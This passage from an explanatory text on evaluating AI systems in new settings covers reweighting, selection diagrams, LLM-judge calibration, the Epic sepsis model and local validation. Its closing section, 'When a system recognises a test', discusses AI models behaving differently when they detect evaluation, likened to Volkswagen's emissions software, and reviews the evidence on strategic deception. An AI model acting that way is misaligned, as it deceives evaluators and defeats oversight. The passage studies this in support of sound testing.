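Here $p_k$ is the share of local cases of type $k$, and $s_k$ is the score the study measured for that type.

Suppose, in the invented case, that the office with the fullest report breaks down its 82% figure. Of its test letters, 70% asked routine questions and 30% complex ones. The assistant's drafts were accurate for 92% of the routine letters and 60% of the complex ones:

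$$0.70 \times 92 + 0.30 \times 60 = 82.4$$

The manager sorts two hundred of the city's recent letters. She finds that 35% are routine, 50% are complex and 15% concern a new housing supplement, which none of the six offices had when they tested the assistant. The types with test results contribute

$$0.35 \times 92 + 0.50 \times 60 = 62.2$$

points. The supplement letters could add anything from 0 points, if every draft were wrong, to 15, if every draft were right. The data therefore support only a range, from 62.2% to 77.2%. Even the top of that range is 5 points below the score in the report.

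Dividing 62.2 by 0.85 gives 73.2%, which is a fair estimate of the assistant's accuracy on the 85% of letters that aren't supplement letters. It holds for the whole office only if the assistant also gets 73.2% of the supplement letters right, and nobody has data on those.

The same formula works for effects. The earlier calculation, in which a gain of 6 points in one office became a loss of 8 in the city, was a reweighting by time to check instead of by type of question.

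### Deciding with a range

When evidence supports only a range, Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the proposed action would be justified across the whole range. If the manager needs at least 60% of drafts to be accurate, she can go ahead without testing the supplement letters. If she needs 80%, she can stop. If she needs 70%, the answer depends on whether the assistant gets at least 52% of the supplement letters right, since (70 − 62.2) ÷ 0.15 = 52. In that case she needs to test supplement letters next, and testing more routine ones would not help.

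She could also narrow the range by making assumptions. If the supplement letters are no easier than routine ones, the top of the range falls to 76.0%. If they are no harder than complex ones, the bottom rises to 71.2%, which is enough for an office that needs 70%. But the second assumption is risky, because the assistant may get almost all of these letters wrong if the vendor has not yet added the supplement's rules.

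Both ends of the range are estimates. With 1,000 test letters and a sample of 200 from the city, the bottom has a standard error of about 2.6 points and the top about 1.9. A cautious manager would allow a few more points on either side.

### How the assumptions fail

The range depends on two assumptions. One is that the assistant performs equally well on a given type of letter in both settings. Statisticians call it *covariate shift* when only the mix of cases changes, and *concept drift* when results change within a type. Reweighting corrects only for covariate shift.

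Suppose the city's complex letters usually involve three benefits, rather than the two in the tests, and accuracy on them is 50% instead of 60%. The range then falls to between 57.2% and 72.2%. The manager could not detect this from the calculation, because the city's letters have no graded drafts yet. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, a paper on evaluating prediction models before deployment, point out that the assumption cannot be tested directly with data of this kind.

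She can still look for warning signs. If the score for complex letters ranged from 45% to 75% across the six offices, she would have little reason to expect 60% in the city. She could also ask what made letters "complex" in the tests and whether the city's letters are complex for the same reason. Grading a few drafts of the city's letters would give her better evidence than either of these checks.

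Performance on what looks like the same task can drop a long way when the text comes from a different source. *Switching Contexts* (Marshall, Thayaparan and colleagues, 2021) tested three older language models that find the names of people, places and organisations in text. All three had learned from one collection of news articles. On other articles from that collection they scored between 88 and 94 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed names and false alarms. When they looked for the same three kinds of name elsewhere, they scored between 52 and 79 on Wikipedia and between 26 and 58 on Twitter posts.

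The other assumption, *overlap*, is that the tests covered every type of case that occurs locally. It is easier to check, but only if the categories are fine enough. If the manager had sorted letters only into routine and complex, she would probably have put the supplement letters with the complex ones. Her estimate would have been a single figure, 71.2%, with no sign that 15% of the letters were of a type nobody had tested.

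Finer categories make it more plausible that performance is the same within each one, but more of them will contain no test cases. Ten yes-or-no features of a letter define 1,024 types, so a test of 1,000 letters can't include every type. For text, Marshall and colleagues propose a rough measure, the share of the target's vocabulary that never appears in the source. It is easy to calculate but doesn't show whether the missing words affect performance.

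The test set can also include a kind of case but have too few examples of it to be useful. In the invented example, each routine test letter gets a weight of 0.5 (0.35 ÷ 0.70) and each complex one a weight of about 1.67 (0.50 ÷ 0.30). The *effective sample size* is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 717, so the 1,000 letters are roughly as informative as 717 equally weighted ones. If only 3% of the test letters had been complex, each complex letter would have had a weight of about 16.7, and the effective sample size would have been about 85, because the estimate would have depended mainly on the 30 complex letters.

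Another problem arises when the study graded only some of its cases. Ulichney and Coston give the example of clinical prediction tools, where researchers often know the outcome only for patients whom doctors chose to test or monitor. Suppose that supervisors in the office with the fullest report had graded one routine draft in ten and one complex draft in two. Out of 1,000 drafts, they would have graded 70 routine and 150 complex ones, with a plain average of 70.2%. Counting each graded routine draft ten times and each graded complex draft twice restores the true figure of 82.4%. Multiplying those weights of ten and two by 0.5 and 1.67 respectively then gives the city's 62.2 points.

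Ulichney and Coston prove that this kind of double correction gives the right answer if overlap holds, results are the same within each type, and the graded cases are typical of their type. In experiments with intensive-care records, their version estimated a model's true error in the target population more accurately than methods that made only one correction. The double correction would fail in the benefits office if supervisors had graded mainly the letters that claimants complained about, because those drafts would be worse than others of their type.

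### Selection diagrams

Settings differ in more than their case types, and someone has to decide which differences to adjust for. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a method for making that decision in a series of papers from 2011 onwards. They start with a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. A *selection diagram* adds a marker labelled S that points to everything that may work differently in the two settings.

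A small diagram for the city office has three items. Arrows run from "assistant" and from "case type" to "correct settlement", and S points to "case type", because the mix differs. S does not point to "correct settlement". That missing arrow is an assumption: for a given type of case, with or without the assistant, the chance of a correct settlement is the same in both places. From this diagram Pearl and Bareinboim's rules derive

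$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

The asterisk marks quantities for the city. Here $y$ is a correct settlement, $x$ is whether the caseworker has the assistant, and $z$ is the case type. The term $do(x)$ means that someone sets $x$, as in a randomised trial, instead of observing it. The formula applies the earlier reweighting to a causal effect.

The diagram is more useful when reweighting would be a mistake. Suppose a third office has the same mix as the tests, 70% routine and 30% complex, so the assistant should score 82.4% there. This office knows only how long its letters are. In the tests, 80% of complex letters were long, compared with 10% of routine ones, so accuracy was 67.2% on long letters and 89.2% on short ones. In the third office, 60% of letters are long because its form has a bigger box to write in. Reweighting by length predicts 76.0%, which is 6.4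 points too low. In the diagram, S points to "length", and length has no effect on accuracy, so under the rules the test score of 82.4% applies without reweighting.

Sometimes the rules produce no formula. Suppose the manager adds an arrow from S to "correct settlement", because the city's local rules may change what the assistant contributes to complex cases. The diagram, the trial data and the city's records would then be consistent with the assistant either raising or lowering correct settlements of those cases by 10 points, so she could not calculate its effect there from that information. The same happens if S points to "time to check" and the trials did not record how much time caseworkers had.

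Bareinboim and Pearl proved that their procedure is complete, meaning that it finds a formula for the answer whenever the diagram and the available data determine that answer. The proof assumes that the diagram is correct, so the formula can be wrong if someone left out an arrow by mistake.

### Recent methods for AI evaluations

The invented case has three types of letter. Real evaluations may involve thousands of texts and raters with different backgrounds, and researchers have to estimate the weights with statistical models that may be wrong.

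Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, address a common version of the problem. A company has ratings of its chatbot from paid online workers, but its users are older, and some of the workers dropped out before they finished. A language model can supply extra ratings by answering as if it were, say, a woman of 70. These simulated ratings are cheap but often wrong. Guerdan and colleagues combine them with the human ratings:

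$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\hat\mu_i \;+\; \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j=1}^{N_s}\hat\alpha_j\,(Y_j-\hat\mu_j)$$

The first term averages a statistical model's predictions $\hat\mu_i$ of how a person would have rated each of the $N_t$ items in the target setting. The model bases these predictions partly on the simulated rating. The second term measures the model's errors on the $N_s$ items from the source, where a human rating $Y_j$ is available unless the rater dropped out, and gives each error a weight $\hat\alpha_j$ that makes the source resemble the target. If the predictions for the target average 70, and the predictions for the source are 8 points too high on average after weighting, the estimate is 62.

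The method is *doubly robust*. Poor weights do little harm if the predictions are right, because the errors then average out to zero, and the second term removes the mistakes in the predictions if the weights are right. Strictly, the product of the error in the predictions and the error in the weights has to be small, so two mediocre models can be enough.

The researchers tested the method on three datasets: a fully artificial one, 1,000 real conversations rated by GPT-5 in place of people, and 300 conversations rated by people. On average, its 95% intervals contained the true value 100%, 93% and 86% of the time, respectively. Intervals around the plain average of the source ratings contained it 6% of the time on the artificial data and never on the other two. Reweighting without any predictions could be even less accurate than the plain average. On the conversations rated by GPT-5, it missed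 the true average by 25.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.3 for the plain average and 0.5 for the doubly robust estimate.

These results come from shifts that the researchers created themselves, and the results assume no concept drift. If older users judge the same answer by a different standard, for reasons that the data don't record, the predictions and the weights are both wrong, so double robustness doesn't help.

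Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, treat that assumption as something to test. They start with a cheap AI judge that scores every answer and a more trusted source of scores for a small share of them. From the answers that have both, they learn a function $f$ that converts a cheap score $S$ into an expected trusted score $Y$. Before they use $f$ on a new system, they collect 50 to 200 trusted scores for that system and check whether the average error is zero:

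$$E[Y - f(S)] = 0$$

If it isn't, they recalibrate or refuse to report an absolute score.

They tried this on five systems that had all answered the same 4,961 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. They derived $f$ from one system's answers and tested it on the other four. It passed for a second run of the same model, for a larger model and for the same model with different instructions. It failed for a system instructed to be unhelpful, overrating its answers by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because every system received the same questions, the mix of questions could not have caused this failure, and reweighting by question type could not have fixed it.

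The trusted scores came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows how well one AI judge can stand in for another, not for people. The test also checks only the average error, so it can miss errors that cancel out, such as overrating long answers and underrating short ones. Passing the test is weak evidence when there are few trusted scores. If individual errors had a standard deviation of 0.2, a test with 100 trusted scores would miss a true average error of 0.04 about half the time.

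Both methods need individual cases from the target, which privacy rules may make unavailable. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (Sheng, Sun and Huang, 2026) describes a method that needs only averages from the target. It uses an existing technique, *entropy balancing*, which gives each person in the source a weight, keeping the weights as nearly equal as possible while making the weighted averages match those published for the target. The resulting estimate can be wrong when a combination of characteristics affects the result. If half the city's letters are complex and 40% come from people writing in a second language, the letters that are both could make up anywhere from 0 to 40% of the total. If accuracy drops by 40 points only on those letters, the overall score could vary by 16 points for the same published averages.

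Sheng and colleagues let the analyst include combinations of characteristics in a model of how the populations differ, and test whether that model fits the averages. They tried the method on American breast cancer records, with 3,140 patients from high-income areas as the source and 1,395 from low-income areas as the target. They knew the target patients' actual death rates, so they could check the estimates. Entropy balancing moved the estimated death rates closer to the true ones but left a gap. A model that combined tumour size with age gave estimates close to the true rates, and its 95% intervals included the true rates.

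In simulations where a combination mattered, entropy balancing's 95% intervals became less reliable as the samples grew. They contained the true value 84% of the time with 500 people in the source and 250 in the target, and 66% of the time with 1,000 in each, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. The new method's intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time, but only when the analyst had chosen the right model. With the wrong model, the new method's errors were about as large as those of entropy balancing.

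The three methods suit people with different data:

| Method | From the study setting | From the target setting |
|---|---|---|
| Guerdan and colleagues | Human ratings, the texts, the raters' characteristics, a record of who dropped out, and simulated ratings | Texts, raters' characteristics and simulated ratings, but no human ones |
| Landesberg and Narayan | Cheap scores, with trusted scores for a small share of answers | Cheap scores for new answers, and 50 to 200 trusted scores |
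| Sheng and colleagues | Each individual's characteristics and outcome | Averages and percentages only |

The manager could use the last of these if one of the six offices gave her its anonymised case records and her council published statistics on its claimants. If she has only the offices' summary reports, she can use only the simple formula, and only when a report gives scores by type.

### Inputs with no known distribution

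Unlike the benefits office, which can count its letters, a company about to release a general chatbot has no record of what its users ask, so it may have no usable values for the $p_k$ in the formula. Records from an earlier product show what people asked that product, but people ask different things once they learn what a new one can do. Later messages in a conversation also depend on the chatbot's earlier replies, so two chatbots with identical users will receive different inputs.

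There is also no agreed list of types. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a rule, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating how much a list leaves out. The chance that the next item is of a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of items seen so far. If a company sorts 1,000 logged questions by topic and 80 of the topics come up only once, about 8% of future questions will be on topics not yet on its list.

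Rare types can matter too. If a dangerous kind of request never appears in 10,000 logged conversations, its true share could still be as high as about 0.03%, or up to 300 requests a month for a service with a million monthly conversations. Attackers make the weights even less meaningful, because they look for whatever works. A prompt that defeats the safeguards may have a share of almost zero until someone posts it online.

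Weighting a chatbot's outputs is difficult for a related reason. Landesberg and Narayan tried to predict the scores of new systems by reweighting answers from an older one. This put pairs of systems in the right order only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance, while grading fresh answers with the calibrated judge did so 94% of the time. The older system had rarely produced the kinds of answer typical of the new ones, and the probabilities needed for the weights were also unreliable. The effective sample size did not reveal these problems, since it was above 80% of the original after the researchers smoothed the weights.

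A developer in this position can publish scores for each type of request and leave the weighting to buyers, who may know their own mix. A buyer who restricts the system to a narrow job can count its inputs, as the manager could by limiting the assistant to certain letters. For attacks, the highest success rate testers can achieve is usually more informative than an average.

### The dispute over transport theory

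Pearl and Bareinboim regard the theory as a general solution to external validity. They complain that earlier writers mostly listed threats, such as differences in people or places, without saying which assumptions would permit a conclusion. With the theory, a researcher states those assumptions in a selection diagram and then uses the rules to work out what follows from them.

Cartwright and the economist Angus Deaton responded to this work in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018). They accept the theorems but object that using them requires knowing the causal structure in both places. On Cartwright's account, researchers choose a randomised trial because they lack that knowledge.

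Advocates rightly reply that anyone who uses a result in a new place relies on such assumptions, whether or not they write them down. A manager who expects 82% accuracy because the report gives that figure is assuming that S points to nothing. The theory also requires less than a complete account of the causes, since the diagram shows which arrows exist but not how strong they are.

But the result depends mostly on the missing arrows, and each one is a strong claim that nothing relevant differs at that point. Someone who isn't sure will draw more arrows from S and may end up with no formula. Mukundan and colleagues argue similarly about prediction, saying that fitting to the recorded variables can't establish that the necessary ones are among them. That takes knowledge of the subject. Anyone using a diagram also has to assume that a label such as "human review" means the same thing in both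 places.

The two positions are compatible on most practical points. Both reject the idea that a trial result applies elsewhere by default, and both make the prediction depend on facts about the target. Pearl and Bareinboim's rules show which facts are needed and when no calculation will be enough. Cartwright would find those facts by searching for support factors and asking what a description means locally. Landesberg and Narayan partly combine the two approaches. Their causal diagram uses dashed arrows to mark where the relationship between the judge's scores and quality may differ, and they then collect trusted scores to check whether it does.

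The remaining disagreement is about how often people know enough to draw a useful diagram, and no theorem can settle that. Deaton and Cartwright seem right that this knowledge is the harder part, at least for programmes that depend on how people behave. The benefits office manager could draw her diagram in ten minutes, but she can't tell from the six reports whether she was right to leave out the arrow from S to "correct settlement". That depends on how the assistant does with the city's own complex cases, and none of the reports includes any of those cases.

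## Checking the prediction on site

The manager can find out how the assistant handles the city's complex cases by giving it some. At first she need not risk anyone's payment, because she can use letters that her office has already answered. *Local validation* means testing a system on the target setting's own cases, before or during use. The usual checks, from the cheapest and safest to the most exposed, are these:

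| Check | Whom an error could harm | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | Nobody, because staff never act on the output | How well the system scores on local cases | Whether using it helps |
| Supervised pilot | A few claimants, with a second reader to protect them | Whether each step works with local staff | The size of the effect, and what happens once the second reader leaves |
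| Staged or randomised rollout | Claimants of the teams that have started | The effect in this office | Slow changes and rare errors |
| Continued monitoring | Any claimant | Changes over time, and some rare errors | What would have happened without the system |

### Running the assistant silently

In a *silent run*, the system works on real local cases but nobody acts on the results. In the invented case, the manager gives the assistant the two hundred recent letters that she sorted earlier, and a supervisor grades the drafts. Of the 200 drafts, 140 are correct. The 95% interval is

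$$0.70 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{200}}$$

or about 64% to 76%. This agrees with the predicted range of 62.2% to 77.2%, and it rules out the 82.4% that the office with the fullest report achieved.

The agreement is weak support for the prediction, because the predicted range was 15 points wide. Results for each type of letter are a stricter test. The table has two sets of results that would both give 140 correct drafts:

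| Type of letter | Letters | Predicted correct | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70 | 64 | 64 | 55 |
| Complex | 100 | 60 | 58 | 60 |
| Housing supplement | 30 | 0 to 30 | 18 | 25 |
| All | 200 | 124 to 154 | 140 | 140 |

In the first, the prediction was right about both types it covered. In the second, only 79% of the routine drafts are correct instead of 92%, a gap of about four standard errors. The city's routine letters differ in some way, and chance good results on the supplement letters have hidden the difference.

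To estimate a score near 70% to within 5 points either way, she needs about 320 letters. She needs about 900 for 3 points and 2,000 for 2 points, because halving the margin takes four times as many letters. If her office required 70% accuracy, 200 letters would be too few to tell whether the score met that requirement.

When the manager tests the assistant on old letters, she should give it each case file as it was on the day the letter arrived, since later notes may contain the answer. She should also test the assistant through the interface her staff will use, because scores can differ between interfaces.

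A silent run tests a score claim but not an effect claim, since no caseworker has used the drafts. She can still use it to calculate how often her staff would have to settle cases correctly when the draft is faulty. Suppose, as in the first invented example, that they settle 800 of 1,000 cases correctly without the assistant, and 95% correctly when they have an accurate draft. If the silent run produces 700 accurate drafts and 300 faulty ones, they would correctly settle 665 of the cases with accurate drafts. To reach the total of 820 she needs, they would have to settle 155 of the 300 cases with faulty drafts correctly, or 52%. She can measure the actual percentage in a pilot.

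### The Epic sepsis model

A well-documented case from medicine shows what local checks can reveal. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had tested it adequately.

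In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured the AUROC, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the model scored 0.63 at Michigan (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*). At the alert threshold Wong's team tested, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were right. For every 1,000 stays, it gave about 180 alerts, 22 of them right, and missed 44 cases.

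The researchers also asked what the alerts added to ordinary care. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time, only 7% of all sepsis cases. An alert about a patient whom doctors are already treating counts towards the model's score, but it is unlikely to help the patient much.

Other hospitals had different results. Patel and colleagues collected eleven results, ranging from 0.54 to 0.72, and calculated an average of 0.65 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70. Estimating the result at a twelfth hospital requires a prediction interval, which the earlier formula puts at about 0.50 to 0.79. The model might therefore be useless there or fairly good. This range is rough, partly because two of the eleven results come from the University of Michigan.

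The mix of patients seems to explain some of the variation. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in the study that produced nine of the results, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. The gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's also had to do with how each defined sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

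Epic released a revised model in 2022 that hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. It did better than the original in all four, but the results still varied:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
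|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The last row shows a support factor. The model needs a blood count to make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour, and hospitals differ in how quickly they get one. The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before that. If the model gave no useful warning for them, it caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan (60% of the 70% included).

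These hospitals were already using the alerts, which makes accuracy harder to measure. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt clinicians to do both, which makes it more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch to the new model, which suggests that the problem was small. But every hospital had previously used alerts from the old model, so there was no recent period without alerts to compare against.

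A silent run avoids this problem. For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the revised model in a Massachusetts hospital group for more than five months in 2024, storing its scores without showing them to clinicians. Across the same 198,494 encounters, the same scores gave an AUROC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis the researchers used. A hospital that compared its own 0.85 with another's 0.94 could therefore mistake a difference in definition for a difference in patients or staff.

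Dutta and colleagues also checked whether the model identified sepsis before clinicians suspected it. When they excluded scores that came after a clinician had ordered a lactic acid test, often a sign of suspected sepsis, the AUROC under one definition dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. Excluding scores that came after orders for antibiotics or blood cultures caused no such drop, so the evidence is mixed. Neither study measured whether the revised model saves lives.

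### Errors too rare to appear in a test

Suppose the supervisor checks 300 drafts for serious errors, such as wrongly telling a claimant that her payments will stop, and finds none. If the true rate of such errors is $p$, the chance of finding none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives approximately

$$p = \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*. Even with no serious errors in 300 drafts, the true rate could be as high as about 1%, which would mean about 300 serious errors a year in an office that answers 30,000 letters. To lower that limit to one in 1,000, the supervisor would need 3,000 drafts without a serious error.

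Clean results are even weaker evidence that a rare harm has become rarer. Kaur considers using a test of 520 prompts to decide whether a model's rate of harmful answers is one in 1,000 or half that. A test with no harmful answers is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it is only weak evidence for the lower rate.

Harder tests can be much more efficient. In another of Kaur's examples, a skilled attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed attack then cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. For a harm with a rate of one in 1,000, it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts with no harmful response to do the same. The rates are illustrative, but the manager can apply the idea by writing letters that a poor assistant would probably get wrong, such as one in which the claimant gives two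 different incomes. These letters would show whether the assistant has a particular weakness, but not how often that weakness would matter in ordinary work.

### Pilots and rollouts

In a supervised pilot, a few caseworkers use the drafts for real letters and a supervisor reads every reply before it goes out. The manager can add faulty drafts to the caseworkers' work and count how many they correct. If they correct 65 of 100, the 95% interval is about 56% to 74%, which is above the 52% she needs.

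A pilot is too small to measure the overall gain, and it usually runs under better conditions than normal. The caseworkers may be volunteers, and they know that someone will reread their work. The supervisor is a support factor that will disappear when the pilot ends.

To measure the effect, the office needs a comparison. It could introduce the assistant one team at a time, drawing lots for the order, and compare teams that have it with teams that are still waiting in the same month. Every team gets the assistant in the end, which makes this easier to accept than a trial in which some never do. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of cases settled correctly without and with the assistant, the number of cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is

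$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\right]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

Detecting a rise from 80% to 85.1%, the gain in the first invented example, takes about 865 cases per group. The city office answers 2,500 letters a month, so it would need three weeks to fill both groups. Detecting a rise from 80% to 82%, the smallest gain that would pay for the licence, takes about 6,000 cases per group, or nearly five months of letters.

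These figures assume that the office randomly selects which letters get a draft. If it randomly selects caseworkers instead, it needs more cases, because cases handled by the same caseworker tend to resemble each other. With 100 cases per caseworker and a correlation of 0.02 between them, it needs about three times as many. Selecting caseworkers may still be better. When the office selects individual letters, a caseworker who has learned from the drafts may also write better letters without them, which would make the assistant's effect look too small.

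A staged rollout can also miss effects that appear only at full scale, like California's teacher shortage, because no team is left to compare against once everyone has the assistant.

### What monitoring can and cannot show

Conditions can change after a successful rollout. When the first wave of COVID-19 reached 24 American hospitals, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% although patient numbers had fallen by 35%, or about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were generally sicker, so more alerts may have been appropriate. The model may also have become less accurate with the new kind of patient. Someone has to check a sample of the alerts to tell these explanations apart, because counting them is not enough.

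Lin and colleagues use California's disengagement reports to argue that comparisons based on monitoring records can mislead. If appeals fall after the city office adopts the assistant, the letters may be more accurate, or they may explain the right to appeal less clearly. The manager would do better to have a supervisor grade 20 randomly chosen letters a week. After three months, the accuracy estimate would have a margin of error of 5 to 6 percentage points.

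Even a perfect audit doesn't show what caseworkers would have achieved without the assistant. To find out, she could withhold drafts for a random 5% of letters, which is 1,500 a year. Grading the replies to these letters and to an equal number answered with the assistant would measure its effect to within about 3 points. If the assistant helps, though, the people who sent those 1,500 letters get worse service, so she should stop withholding drafts once the effect is clear.

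### Recurring local validation

In a 2023 article in *Nature Medicine*, Alexey Youssef and colleagues proposed replacing the external validation of medical AI with recurring local validation. Under the usual approach, a model that passes a test at another hospital counts as validated. Under their proposal, each hospital would test a model on its own patients before using it and regularly afterward. The results for the sepsis model support this proposal, since a particular hospital could not have predicted its own results from any of the published figures. Patel and colleagues also recommend local validation before use, as do Wong and colleagues.

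One objection to repeated checks is their cost. If grading a letter costs £10, as in an earlier example, checking 200 letters every three months costs £8,000 a year. Repeated checks also produce false alarms. If nothing has changed, four checks a year, each at the usual 5% threshold, have a 19% chance of producing at least one.

Small sites face a more serious problem, because they may never have enough cases. A hospital needs about 370 sepsis cases to estimate, to within 5 percentage points, the share that a model catches. At MetroHealth's sepsis rate of 2.2%, that takes nearly 17,000 patients, or more than three years for a hospital that sees 5,000 a year. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study together had 102 cases under one definition of sepsis and 19 under another. If the model caught 60% of cases, the margin of error would be about 10 points with 102 cases and 22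 with 19.

Hospitals also differ in their ability to run such tests. Wong and colleagues note that many adopt sepsis tools without testing them locally. If regulators required local testing, hospitals without data analysts might have to give up useful tools or run tests too weak to find a fault. Hospitals could share staff and methods. The vendor could also supply the testing software, but it would then have some control over the evidence about its own product.

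Replacing outside evidence altogether seems a mistake, since it is most useful where local evidence is scarce. Suppose the manager combines the six offices' average gain of 6 points with the result of a local trial, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. The six offices should count for about 46% of her estimate after a trial of 200 cases, and about 15% after 1,000. Like the prediction interval, these percentages assume that the city is much like the six offices, and they should be lower if it isn't.

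### Reusing a trial after an update

In June the vendor replaces version 3 of the assistant with version 4. The office has already run a randomised trial of version 3 and would like to avoid another. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) works out when the results of an old trial can be used to put bounds on the effect of a new model.

Chen and Oberst begin with the cases in which the new model gives the same output as the old one, because the trial shows what happened after that output. But the outcome may also depend on how much people trust the model, which depends on its general performance. They therefore assume that, for a given output, better general performance never makes the outcome worse. If the new model performs at least as well as the old one, the trial result for these cases is then a minimum for the new model's result. For cases where the output is new, the trial provides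 no information, so the minimum is the worst possible outcome.

Write $q$ for the share of cases with the same output, and $\bar{y}$ for the share of those that caseworkers settled correctly in the trial. The guaranteed share of correct settlements with the new version is then

$$L = q\,\bar{y}$$

because the worst outcome for the remaining cases is that caseworkers settle none of them correctly. Suppose caseworkers settled 80% correctly without the assistant, and 85.1% with version 3, including 85.1% of the cases where version 4 makes no difference. If version 4 changes the output in 20 of every 1,000 cases, the guaranteed figure is 834, a gain of at least 34. If it changes 100, the figure is 766, which is below the 800 they settle without any assistant, so the old trial cannot rule out harm. To guarantee a gain of 20, the update can change at most about 36 cases in 1,000.

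The direction of a change matters too. If a hospital raises the threshold for an alert, every patient who still gets one would have got one in the trial. If it lowers the threshold, some patients will get alerts that no similar patient got in the trial, so the trial doesn't show how alerts affect them.

A more accurate model can lead to worse outcomes, so accuracy can't replace this analysis. In a simulation, Chen and Oberst compared two new alert models for a disease. Under the values they chose, the first model is 62.5% accurate and about 48% of patients survive, while the second is 47.5% accurate and about 71% survive. The more accurate model alerts doctors to obvious cases, where an alert makes little difference.

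The assumption about trust may fail for the benefits office. If version 4 has a better reputation, caseworkers may check its drafts less carefully and send out a faulty one that they would have caught with version 3. Chen and Oberst recommend including at least two models in the original trial, partly so that this assumption can be checked. If outcomes are worse with the better model in cases where both gave the same output, the assumption is false.

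The method suits systems with a few possible outputs, such as an alert or no alert. Version 4 will word almost every letter differently, so the manager would have to treat two drafts as the same if they contain the same decision and figures. Treating them as the same would be wrong if the new wording made errors harder to notice.

### When a system recognises a test

An AI system may behave differently when its input looks like a test, for example because it contains invented names or a question from a published benchmark. In 2015 American regulators announced similar behaviour in Volkswagen diesel cars, which the company had fitted with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during testing. Measurements on ordinary roads had shown higher emissions than the tests did. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model might learn a similar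 pattern in training without anyone intending it.

More testing of the same kind may not help. Kaur points out that if a model follows a single strategy whenever it detects a test, all the results depend on that strategy. A thousand safe answers might then show only how the model behaves in tests.

It is unclear how often this happens. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that could make AI systems hard to control. They judged the evidence for strategic deception "weakly plausible", their term for positive evidence with significant weaknesses. They found that the evidence on situational awareness, which includes a system's knowledge of its own circumstances, leaned slightly against it, but that judgement depended heavily on how they scored the studies. None of the studies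 had high external validity. The studies also covered only systems available by mid-2025, so they are poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

One remedy is to test a new model on records of real conversations, used with permission and without personal details. Such tests have fewer signs of being artificial and a more realistic mix of requests. They are less suitable for agents that take actions, because the developer can't let an agent pay out real money during a test, and a simulated payment system may reveal that it is being tested.

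The manager's silent run is a test of this kind, since it uses her claimants' own letters. She can also compare its results with those after launch. If the same supervisor finds 92% of routine drafts correct in the silent run and 80% after launch, with letters of the same difficulty and the same version of the assistant, the test differed from live use in some way. Waiting for such a difference to appear is not acceptable for the most dangerous behaviour. Uuk and colleagues warn that people may be unable to detect the worst incidents or recover from them, and that it may be impossible to test some dangerous properties both realistically and responsibly.

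### What EU law asks about the setting

If the city were in the European Union, the AI Act might apply to its assistant. The Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including some that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. In Mukundan and colleagues' summary, Articles 9 and 10 cover risk management, testing and the quality of data in context for these systems, and Articles 13 to 15 cover information for the organisation using them, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

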